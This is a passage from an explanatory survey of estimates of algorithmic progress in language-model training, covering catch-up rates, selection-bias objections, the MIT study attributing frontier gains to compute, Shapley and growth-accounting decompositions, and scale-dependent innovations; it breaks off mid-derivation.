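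Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress, because it needs only release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Hernandez and Brown's comparisons with AlexNet measured catch-up. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how good an old recipe would have been with far more compute than anyone gave it, which researchers usually have to extrapolate from a scaling law. Scher argues that catch-up could well be faster than frontier progress, because a developer who follows knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability.

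Scher took 13 capability levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and for each level listed the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. A line through those models shows how fast the compute needed for that level fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold gain a year, meaning the required compute halved every 2.9 months. A mean weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was 57-fold (rounded to 60 in the title), or a halving every two months.

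The rates vary widely between score levels. The gain was about 9-fold a year at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25, and about 30,000-fold at 45, where the estimate rests on six models released within seven months. Excluding that level lowers the weighted mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median of 16-fold is a better summary of the data because it hardly depends on any one level.

Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, criticised the estimate in the comments on the post. He thought two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Both were reputed to compensate for a poor training recipe with a lot of compute, so their efficiency would be easy for later models to beat. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a mean of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim.

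Shah's other objections still stand. Developers of later models may have trained more directly towards the benchmarks, and more of the test questions may have leaked into the training text. Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer, so the fall in training compute overstates the fall in total compute. Shah nonetheless agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and used an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Shah predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about $3 \times 10^{23}$, a 13-fold reduction. Scher's overall guess for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

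### Anson Ho's survey of rates

In his survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds that these estimates, including their error ranges, run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. All of them come from existing models rather than experiments. Some fit a formula, as the 2024 study did, and others draw a line through the models that used the least compute at each capability level, as Scher did. Because each line has so few models, the second method sometimes gives absurd answers. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that pace lasted a year, the gain would be $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million-fold.

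| Estimate | What it covers | Central gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | most capable models on joined benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | best recipes at each date | 9 | 3 to 40 |
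| MIRI, 2025, median | catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | none given |
| MIRI, 2025, weighted mean | catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 57 | none given |
| Epoch AI, 2026, Anson Ho's own guess | all training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The central estimates differ by a factor of about 20, partly because they measure different things. The lower ones mainly cover the main training run, while the higher ones include some gains from post-training. No study captures those gains fully, because developers publish so little about the compute they spend on post-training. Catch-up should also be faster than frontier progress. The table supports a gain of several times a year.

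Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he admits the guess is rough. As part of his evidence, he compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute. The open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, did much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. He estimates that this is a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. He also cites comments about the pace by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as support.

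Ho is still uneasy about the guess of 10-fold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, and at that rate the newer recipe should be about a million times as efficient. But the two designs are not that different, so he suspects that much of the gain came from better data and a few ideas that become more valuable with scale.

### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill's warning about developers who test recipes before they decide how much to spend was the reason for caution about the vision estimates. He aimed it first at the 2024 language-model study, and there he worked out the mathematics. The 2024 formula gives every developer in a given year an equally good recipe, so Whitfill adds a term $\epsilon$ for how much better or worse a developer's recipe is than the average of its year. To keep the algebra short he ignores the number of weights and the irreducible loss, and takes logarithms:

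$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\epsilon$$

Researchers can look up the loss $L$, the data $D$ and the date $Y$, but not $\epsilon$, so they fit the formula without the last term. This would be harmless if $\epsilon$ were unrelated to $D$. If better recipes tend to come with more data, the estimate of $\beta$ is too high, and the estimated rate of progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, is too low. If better recipes tend to come with less data, both errors are reversed.

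Whitfill's result has a simple form. Let $r$ be the true yearly rate of progress in the use of data, $g$ the yearly growth of the data itself, both in logarithms, and put a hat on each estimated value. His equations then rearrange to

$$\hat r + g = (r + g)\,\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}$$

Suppose data efficiency and the amount of data both double every year, so effective data grows by two doublings a year. If the fitted $\beta$ is half its true value, the estimated growth is four doublings a year. One of these comes from the growth in data, so the other three are attributed to algorithmic progress, and a true 2-fold gain is estimated as 8-fold. If the fitted $\beta$ is one and a half times its true value, the same gain is estimated as about 1.3-fold.

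Either direction is plausible. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. Alternatively, a company with a clearly better recipe may already lead the market with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for more data.

Whitfill compares two estimates of $\beta$. Controlled experiments, in which the same people train models of different sizes with one recipe, give about 0.37 for the scaling law that Ho and colleagues built on. Ho and colleagues' own fit to published models gives about 0.04. If 0.37 is right and nothing else changes, their study overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values could differ for many other reasons.

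There are good reasons to doubt the full factor of nine. Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and attributed it to the size of the models in their dataset. About 80 percent of those with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. In much of that range, Hoffmann's scaling law and the older one of Kaplan and colleagues have similar slopes, so the data can hardly be used to distinguish them. The fit by Ho and colleagues implies that loss falls with compute to the power of about 0.05, which is almost exactly what Kaplan and colleagues measured, also in controlled experiments with a fixed recipe.

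The calculation behind the factor of nine also corrects $\beta$ but not $\beta_{\text{year}}$, although in Whitfill's equations an error in one causes an error in the other. With both corrected, $\beta = 0.37$ would imply some algorithmic progress only if the datasets in the sample grew by less than about 12 percent a year. The leading models' datasets grew far faster, so in this simplified version of the problem, selection can explain only part of the gap.

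Even a partial bias would matter. If datasets doubled every year and the true $\beta$ were 0.05 rather than the fitted 0.04, the yearly gain in data efficiency would fall from about 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold. An error of 0.01 in one coefficient is small compared with the differences between published scaling laws, and the 2024 data cannot rule it out.

Anson Ho accepts most of this. In his survey for Epoch AI, he calls the assumption of equal recipes clearly false and describes the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks severalfold progress a year is likely, because different approaches all point to it and he doubts that this is a coincidence. Their agreement gives only limited support, because, as Ho says, the approaches share most of their weaknesses. If the leading developers chose their compute based on their recipes, that choice affects all the datasets.

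The Rosetta Stone estimate partly answers the objection. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the value of extra compute from models that share a recipe, so differences between developers could not distort it. The method is good, but it relies on twelve models from one company, whose third model family gives a different result from the first two.

### What would settle the rate

An experiment could break the link between recipe and compute. Researchers would train models with, say, a 2018 recipe and a 2023 recipe, each at a range of compute budgets. The researchers would choose the budgets, rather than developers with a stake in the outcome. Whitfill suggests assigning compute or recipes at random. If that costs too much, he would look for an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their recipes. A chip shortage that hit some companies harder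 than others might work.

Ho's list overlaps with this. He would like to see experiments that remove one improvement at a time at much larger scales than academic groups can afford, and an estimate of progress in post-training, for which there is too little public compute data. Existing models also cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day, and measuring frontier progress depends on that comparison. The developers of the largest models are in the best position to run such tests, and Ho suspects that some of their researchers may already have good answers. Ho and Whitfill have since argued, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the debate over whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

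## The case that compute does most of the work

Training recipes can improve severalfold a year and still account for a minor part of AI progress, because developers have been raising training compute at the same time, often faster. The largest attempt to separate the two contributions is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT. They analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and concluded that training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance among the highest-scoring models of their time.

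### One equation for 809 models

Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025 for models anyone can download. Mertens and colleagues added scores for proprietary models, looked up the number of training tokens in papers and on company pages, and calculated training compute with the usual $6ND$. Their main test is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with scores adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. They fitted this equation:

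$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ as a fraction, and the left side is the log-odds of that score, a scale on which going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. Training compute is $c_i$. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for every model released in the same one of three periods, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. The term $\nu_j$ is the same for every model from one developer and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder for each model.

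The fitted $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 30 percent to about 49 percent. Dividing the other effects by $\beta_c$ converts them into compute-efficiency gains. For models released between July 2024 and March 2025, $\delta_t$ is 0.69 higher than for those released between October 2022 and September 2023, which is equivalent to using $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or about 7.5, times as much compute. Microsoft and Nvidia get about 60 times as much out of each operation as small developers do, and DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much.

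### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

The best-scoring model in the first period of the data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent and used about $10^{23.9}$ FLOP. The best in the last period is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent and used about $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much. The scores differ by 2.5 in log-odds, which the equation splits as follows.

| Component | Contribution in log-odds |
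|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between developers | +0.3 |
| Left over for the two models | −1.3 |

The equation attributes more than the whole gain to compute. It predicts that Llama 2 with 5,000 times the compute and no other change would have scored about 89 percent, higher than GPT-4.5. The last line is negative because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date, while Llama 2 70B scored higher than it predicts for a Meta model. On this reading, OpenAI reached the top score with a comparatively inefficient model by using far more compute.

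This is the strongest evidence for compute, and it held up under several checks. On a second benchmark, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems called MATH, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, but compute remained the dominant factor at the frontier. Using shorter time periods or differently shaped curves hardly changed the results.

The compute figures for large proprietary models are guesses from a website, LifeArchitect.ai, so Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on it. The best model of the last period is then DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2 percent with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2, and the extra compute is worth 1.5 in log-odds. The two scores differ by 1.8, so compute still gets about four-fifths of the gain. (The published table gives the total as 2.5, and its four components add up to only 1.2, so at least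 one number in it is wrong.)

Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without access to ever more compute. They also expect progress at the frontier to slow markedly if compute grows more slowly than it has.

### How far to trust the frontier figure

The headline figure of 80 to 90 percent is compute's share of a score's level, while the table above splits a gain in score. Mertens and colleagues added up the components behind each top score and calculated compute's share of the total, which was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. But compute enters as a logarithm, which has no natural zero, so the share depends on where the count starts. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about $10^{18}$ FLOP, but starting at $10^{21}$ would give about 62 and 84 percent. The starting point doesn't affect the split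 of the gain because it cancels out.

The share of the gain attributed to compute does depend on the slope $\beta_c$. The value of 0.79 comes from all 809 models, most of which are far smaller than GPT-4.5. For the 61 larger models from major developers, the slope is only 0.47, with a standard error of 0.12. With that slope, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds rather than 2.9, and so accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

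The estimate of shared progress is even less stable. The same coefficients imply a gain of about 2-fold when the sample is limited to the major developers, and about 50-fold when it is limited to their larger models. Taken literally, the main estimate also implies that shared recipes did not improve between the second period and the third, because the two coefficients are 0.70 and 0.69. That is hard to believe, but the standard errors are large enough to hide a fair amount of progress. The 7.5-fold figure is best read as a rough estimate.

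The starting point is a bigger concern. Llama 2 70B was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, in March 2023. The frontier in the data therefore begins with an open model that was behind the real frontier and ends with one of the largest models anyone had trained. Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 came out about 19 months apart. Epoch AI's figure of 5-fold growth a year for frontier language models would give about 13-fold growth over that time, compared with 5,000-fold in the data.

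Shared progress, by contrast, grew at close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. The middles of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so a 7.5-fold gain is about 3.5-fold a year. The high share for compute therefore comes almost entirely from the jump in compute between these two models. If compute had grown 13-fold alongside the 7.5-fold gain, it would have accounted for about 56 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. That is still more than half, but it makes a much weaker case for compute.

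Mertens and colleagues also left ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, out of the main results because their data does not include the compute these models use when they answer. When they included the ten, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Their data ends in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming common, so scale's share of progress may well have changed since then.

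Whitfill objected that developers with better recipes may also choose different amounts of compute. This study is better protected against that problem than earlier studies, because its developer term $\nu_j$ absorbs any advantage that a company has throughout the period. The term cannot account for one company testing several recipes and giving the best one the most compute.

### Why compute explains only a third of the differences between models

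In the same data, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45 percent among the models of major developers. Shared progress explains 3 to 10 percent, depending on the sample, and differences between developers explain 14 to 34 percent. The remaining 32 to 47 percent is specific to individual models.

Unlike the frontier split, these percentages measure how well knowing two models' compute, date or developer would predict which one scores higher. They depend on how much each factor varies within the sample. If all 809 models had used the same compute, compute would explain none of the variation, no matter how much extra compute would have helped them. Shared progress gets a small share for a similar reason, because it benefited all models released in the same period equally.

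Efficiency also varies among the major developers' models. After adjusting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. For comparison, compute varies by a factor of 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the models in the sample.

How Mertens and colleagues assigned compute also plays a part. Many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing model a little further for a particular purpose. Mertens and colleagues gave each of these the token count of its base model, and 770 of the entries go back to 211 base models. Two versions of the same base therefore have practically the same compute in the data but may score quite differently. In the equation, that difference has to be attributed to something other than compute.

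The pattern reverses below the frontier, where later models have matched earlier ones with much less compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that reached 15 percent on MMLU-Pro. Google's Flan UL2 did it with about $10^{23.1}$ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did it with $10^{21.4}$, about 50 times less. Using less compute lowered Minitron's score by 1.4 in log-odds, but shared progress added back 0.7 and the difference between developers added 0.8. Including small developers raises the reduction in compute to nearly 8,000-fold, though Mertens and colleagues don't publish the details behind this figure.

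A model had already passed 15 percent in January 2023, and the data ends in March 2025. Even if the reductions took all 26 months, they come to at least 6-fold and 60-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median of 16-fold and a weighted mean of 57-fold, which are in the same range, so two quite different analyses both indicate that catch-up is fast. Both probably overstate how much compute developers saved, because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train any larger model from which a smaller one was distilled.

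The results for the frontier and for the 15 percent threshold come from the same equation, with the same 7.5-fold gain in it. At the threshold the score is fixed, so a smaller model can reach it only with a better recipe, and the contribution of compute is negative. At the frontier the score can rise, and developers spent their budgets on training models thousands of times larger. The equation therefore attributes most of the improvement there to compute, although recipes improved as much as in the threshold case.

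### Shapley decomposition

The older estimates for images and language also included shares, but these came from a different method, the Shapley decomposition from game theory. It divides the improvement from one model to the next among compute, data and the recipe by starting from the old model, changing these causes one at a time and recording what each change adds. The results depend on the order of the changes, because a better recipe may help a small model more than a large one, so the method averages each cause's contribution over all six possible orders. The shares always add up to the whole improvement, and two causes with identical effects get identical shares.

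Erdil and Besiroglu applied this to their formula for image models, and Ho and colleagues applied it to theirs for language models. Both groups calculated what their fitted formulas predict for the in-between models, such as a version of AlexNet with the compute of a 2021 model, instead of training them. Some results are below, with shares rounded. LSTMs are a kind of recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a text one token at a time, and Gopher is a large model that DeepMind released in 2021.

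| From | To | Compute or model size | Data | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 (images) | 29% | none | 71% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 (images) | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L (images) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| RNN, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher, 2021 | 56% | 31% | 13% |

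For images, the recipe accounts for 25 to 70 percent of the improvement across all pairs, and Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 30 to 55 percent to compute. They call the two about equally important, with the recipe mattering more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. Measuring improvement in log-odds instead of percentage points changed the shares by less than three points.

For language, Ho and colleagues credit the recipe with 5 to 40 percent of progress, and larger models and datasets, which they count together as compute, with the other 60 to 95 percent. They also estimate a 22,000-fold gain from recipes and a million-fold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is then 58 percent, which they describe as slightly under two-thirds. They reached the million-fold figure by assuming that compute doubled every six months. Over nine years, that rate gives only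 260,000-fold growth, but using this figure lowers compute's share by just two or three points because the difference is small on a logarithmic scale.

Older computing problems show a similar pattern. Erdil and Besiroglu report that hardware has been about twice as important as software in computer chess. For linear programming, a standard optimization problem, hardware became 20 times faster over about two decades, while algorithms became 9 times faster, or 50 times faster for a harder variant. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 58 percent of the combined speedup for linear programming and 43 percent for the harder variant. Researchers studying logic puzzles called SAT problems ran new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones, and the two combinations solved about the same number of problems.

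The recipe's share of progress in language models seems to have fallen over time. Besiroglu told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that recipes have probably kept improving at a steady rate while compute growth sped up. Ho and colleagues found no slowdown in recipe progress after the transformer, which is consistent with this. Lukas Finnveden, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had no part in the study, told CSAIL that compute should keep contributing most of the progress as long as compute budgets grow at least 4-fold a year.

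Compute accounts for more than half of the growth in effective compute only when it grows faster than algorithms improve. If algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, the main estimate from Ho and colleagues, compute growing 4-fold a year accounts for 58 percent. But if Anson Ho's later guess of 10-fold is right, even compute growing 5-fold a year accounts for only 41 percent, and this measure no longer supports the case for compute.

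### The LSTM and the transformer

The table's split for the change from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer is hard to accept. It attributes 79 percent of the improvement to the larger number of weights and only 21 percent to the recipe, even though researchers replaced the whole design of the network, the largest single change of the decade.

This happens because the formula has no term for architecture, and the recipe in it improves only with the calendar date. For the step from 2016 to 2018, the formula adds two average years of recipe progress, regardless of what researchers invented in those years. An LSTM of the same size, trained on the same data in 2018, would have produced the same row.

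Ho and colleagues separately estimated that the switch to the transformer was worth almost two years of average progress, which leaves hardly any of that allowance for other improvements in those two years.

The 79 percent figure also depends on the assumption that the LSTM would have gained as much from the extra weights as the transformer did, which there is good reason to doubt. Ho and colleagues cite work showing that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale, and they suggest that the transformer may have given developers a convenient way to use more compute. Part of what is listed in the table as parameter scaling may then have been possible only because of the new architecture. They also warn that larger budgets and better recipes tended to arrive together in their data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

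Nobody knows how an LSTM with that many weights would have done on the same text, so we can't tell how much of the 79 percent to credit to the transformer. The same problem affects every row to some extent, but it is worst where the recipe changed abruptly.

### Whether a fraction is well defined

Even with perfect data, the share of credit that compute gets depends on what one is trying to explain. Suppose training compute rises 100-fold and the training recipe becomes 10 times as efficient, so effective compute rises 1,000-fold.

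In logarithms, compute gets $\log 100 / \log 1000$, or 67 percent, whichever change comes first.

Applying the Shapley method to effective compute itself gives a different answer. Effective compute rises from 1 to 1,000, a gain of 999 units. If the extra compute comes first, it raises the total from 1 to 100, adding 99 units. If it comes after the better recipe, it raises the total from 10 to 1,000, adding 990. The extra compute therefore contributes 544.5 units on average, or 55 percent of the gain.

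Users care about what a model can do, so one might prefer to explain its error. If error equals effective compute to the power of −0.1, it falls from 1 to 0.501. Compute accounts for 0.369 of that reduction if it is counted before algorithmic progress and 0.293 if it is counted after. The average is 0.331, or 66 percent of the total reduction of 0.499.

| What one wants to explain | Share of compute if it comes first | Share if it comes second | Average (Shapley) |
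|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of effective compute | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Effective compute | 10% | 99% | 55% |
| Error | 74% | 59% | 66% |

The differences come from an interaction term, the part of the gain that appears only when both changes happen together. If compute rises by a factor $a$ and the recipe improves by a factor $b$, the gain in effective compute is

$$ab - 1 = (a-1) + (b-1) + (a-1)(b-1)$$

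With $a = 100$ and $b = 10$, this is $999 = 99 + 9 + 891$. Compute alone would have added 99 units and the recipe alone 9. The other 891 units, 89 percent of the gain, come from applying the better recipe to the extra compute, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. The Shapley method gives half of them to each, which is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that it is correct.

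For the error, the interaction has the opposite sign. Compute alone would remove 0.369 and the recipe alone 0.206, a total of 0.575, but together they remove 0.499. The difference of 0.076 is error that either one would have removed. With logarithms there is no interaction, so the order makes no difference.

The split of credit changes again for a capability that appears only above some threshold of effective compute. If the threshold is 500, neither change is enough alone, and the Shapley method gives each half of the credit. If the threshold is 50, compute alone is enough and the recipe alone is not, so compute gets all the credit.

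The frontier comparison of Mertens and colleagues has the same ambiguity when measured in percentage points. Shared progress would raise Llama 2's score from 30 to 46 percent if it came before the 5,000-fold rise in compute, but only from 89 to 94 percent if it came after. They report log-odds to avoid this, because the effects in their equation then add up. That is sensible for a score that cannot exceed 100 percent, but someone who cares about the number of correct answers would get different shares.

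### The residual

Economists faced this problem decades earlier. To explain why an economy grows, they measure how much capital and labour have grown, weight each by its share of national income, and subtract the result from output growth. Suppose output grows 3 percent a year, capital grows 3 percent with a weight of one third, and labour grows 1.5 percent with a weight of two thirds. Capital and labour then account for 1 percentage point each. The remaining point is called the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, whose 1957 paper made the method standard. Economists usually call it total factor productivity and treat it as a measure of better technology.

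Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a remainder. They work out how much of a model's capability the growth in training compute explains, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the equivalent remainder for the American economy a measure of ignorance, because it included everything nobody had measured.

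In AI, the remainder includes better architectures and training methods, better data, unmeasured post-training, deliberate training towards a benchmark, and errors in the compute figures. If GPT-4.5 used only a third of the compute that LifeArchitect.ai estimates, compute's contribution in the frontier comparison would fall by 0.38 in log-odds, and the model's remainder would rise by the same amount. GPT-4.5 might then look like an ordinary OpenAI model, even though only the compute estimate had changed.

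Growth accounting in economics works with small yearly changes, where the interaction between causes is tiny, but comparisons of AI models cover factors of hundreds or thousands, where the interaction can be most of the gain. Working in logarithms, as economists effectively do, removes the problem only if a better recipe gives the same gain at every scale, an assumption Cunningham and colleagues reject.

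### Which fraction answers which question

Logarithms are useful for dividing the growth of effective compute between compute and training recipes when a forecaster plans to extrapolate each part. The shares don't depend on which part is counted first, and the logarithmic growth rates can be added from year to year. By this measure, compute has accounted for roughly 55 to 60 percent of the growth for language models if recipes improve about 3-fold a year, and less than half if they improve 10-fold.

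The Shapley method is a fair way to explain one particular improvement, such as the drop in error between two named models, as long as the underlying formula has a term for whatever changed. It has no such term for the change from the LSTM to the transformer. Someone buying a model, or asking why one company's models beat another's, needs to look at the variation across models released at about the same time, and compute explains perhaps a third to a half of that variation.

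The right measure for catch-up is how far the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues distinguish this from how much capability rises at a fixed compute budget, which matters more to a developer whose budget has stopped growing. In both cases the recipe explains the entire change, since compute shrinks or stays constant.

The shares don't measure how much progress would have been lost if one cause had been missing. In the worked example, effective compute would have reached 10 instead of 1,000 without the extra compute, a loss of 99 percent. Without the better recipe it would have reached 100, a loss of 90 percent. These losses add up to more than 100 percent, so they are not shares of a total, but they are the relevant figures for a government considering a limit on training compute. Under such a limit, progress in recipes would remain, at about 3-fold a year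 on the estimates of Ho and colleagues. That assumes recipes would keep improving at the same rate on a fixed compute budget, but Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured gain came from the growth of compute.

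## Whether a few ideas that grow with scale explain the gains

Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000-fold gain for language models by assuming that a better recipe improves compute efficiency by the same factor at every amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues, who include Neil Thompson from the MIT study of 809 models, tested that assumption with their own training runs. They concluded that most of the gain came from two changes that helped small models little and large models a great deal. Such changes are scale-dependent innovations, meaning that their compute-efficiency gains grow with training compute.

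In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, and they repeat that figure in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference. Their revised version of November 2026 reports a 3,360-fold gain, about half as large. The main conclusion is the same in both versions.

### Ablations at small scale

An ablation removes or reverts one component of a model to find out what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer that had only 3.6 million weights and changed one component at a time. For each variant they tried several learning rates, which set the size of each weight adjustment. Then they compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that all of them could reach. (At that loss a model is as uncertain as someone choosing among 200 equally likely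 tokens, so these are very weak models.)

| Change to the recipe | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network, where older designs did so afterwards | 1.87 |
| The optimizer AdamW in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary in place of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU in place of GeLU) | 1.17 |
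| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the activation function, the rescaling, the word-order encoding and the schedule all at once, they got something close to the original 2017 transformer. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute than this one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older recurrent design. Multiplying the individual gains gave an expected 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

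Their explanation is that the parts of a modern network suit each other, so a single old part does more damage there than in the old network. This matters for anyone who adds up progress from published papers, because each paper usually reports the gain from one change to an otherwise up-to-date recipe. The combined figures are also rougher than they look. The main figures come from fitted curves. When the researchers used individual training runs instead, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the 2017 version and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

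Some improvements are hard to test in tiny models, so they took the size of those gains from the literature. They assumed a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, a 3-fold gain from better datasets and a 1.6-fold gain from better tokenizers. This brings their total small-scale gain to about 76-fold. The estimate of Ho and colleagues is 290 times larger.

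### How a gain can grow without a new idea

A difference in slope can produce a factor of that size. Suppose two recipes reach the same loss at some compute $C_\times$, and above that point the loss falls faster under the new recipe. Write $a$ for the scaling exponent of the old recipe and $b$ for that of the new one. The old recipe with compute $C$ has a loss proportional to $(C/C_\times)^{-a}$, leaving aside the part that no scaling removes. The new recipe reaches the same loss with compute $C/f$, so

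$$\left(\frac{C}{C_\times}\right)^{-a} = \left(\frac{C/f}{C_\times}\right)^{-b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(C) = \left(\frac{C}{C_\times}\right)^{1-a/b}$$

If the old algorithm's scaling exponent is 0.8 times the new one's and their curves cross at $10^{15}$ FLOP, the efficiency gain is the old algorithm's compute divided by $10^{15}$ FLOP, raised to the power 0.2.

| Compute used with the old recipe | Gain of the new recipe |
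|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ FLOP | 1 |
| $10^{18}$ FLOP | 4 |
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 10 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 40 |

The recipe is the same from the top row to the bottom row. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, the gain grows by 38 percent a year, and someone comparing each year's leading models with the old recipe would count this growth as algorithmic progress.

The size of the gain also depends on which model one holds fixed. If the new recipe uses $10^{23}$ FLOP, the old recipe needs $10^{25}$ FLOP to match it, a gain of 100. The gain of 40 in the table instead holds the old recipe fixed at $10^{23}$ FLOP. The two gains are equal when the curves are parallel, so earlier studies had no reason to distinguish them.

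### LSTMs and transformers of many sizes

To test whether real recipes behave this way, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, 2017-style transformers and modern transformers at a dozen or more sizes each, the largest with 29 million weights. All the models trained on the same web text in passages of 128 tokens. For each family, they searched for the best learning rate at 11 sizes and used the trend to set it for the other sizes. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs.

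They then fitted a power law to the part of the loss above 1.9, their estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach. Subtracting this floor makes the exponents larger than the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found without subtracting one.

| Recipe | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern | 0.093 |

The LSTM's exponent is about three quarters of the older transformer's, a little larger difference than in the worked example. The two transformers' curves are almost parallel, so six years of small improvements shifted the curve but barely changed its slope. Training a transformer with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW did not change the slope much either.

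*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists what the first version implied at different scales. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 28-fold at $10^{17}$, both within the range of the experiments. Extrapolating to the compute that the transformer's inventors used in 2017 gives a 91-fold gain.

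### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The other innovation is a rule for dividing a compute budget. Training compute is about $6ND$, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more weights $N$ and more training tokens $D$. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 putting most of any extra compute into weights. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and tokens should grow at similar rates. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to demonstrate it.

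The two rules give very different advice. For a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues give for Kaplan's rule lead to a model with 41 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule leads to about 5 billion weights and 320 billion tokens.

Testing this at full size was beyond their budget, so they calculated the effect. They took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as true and worked out the loss $L_K(C)$ of a model trained under Kaplan's rule with compute $C$. Then they asked how much compute a Chinchilla-style model would need to reach the same loss. The gain is

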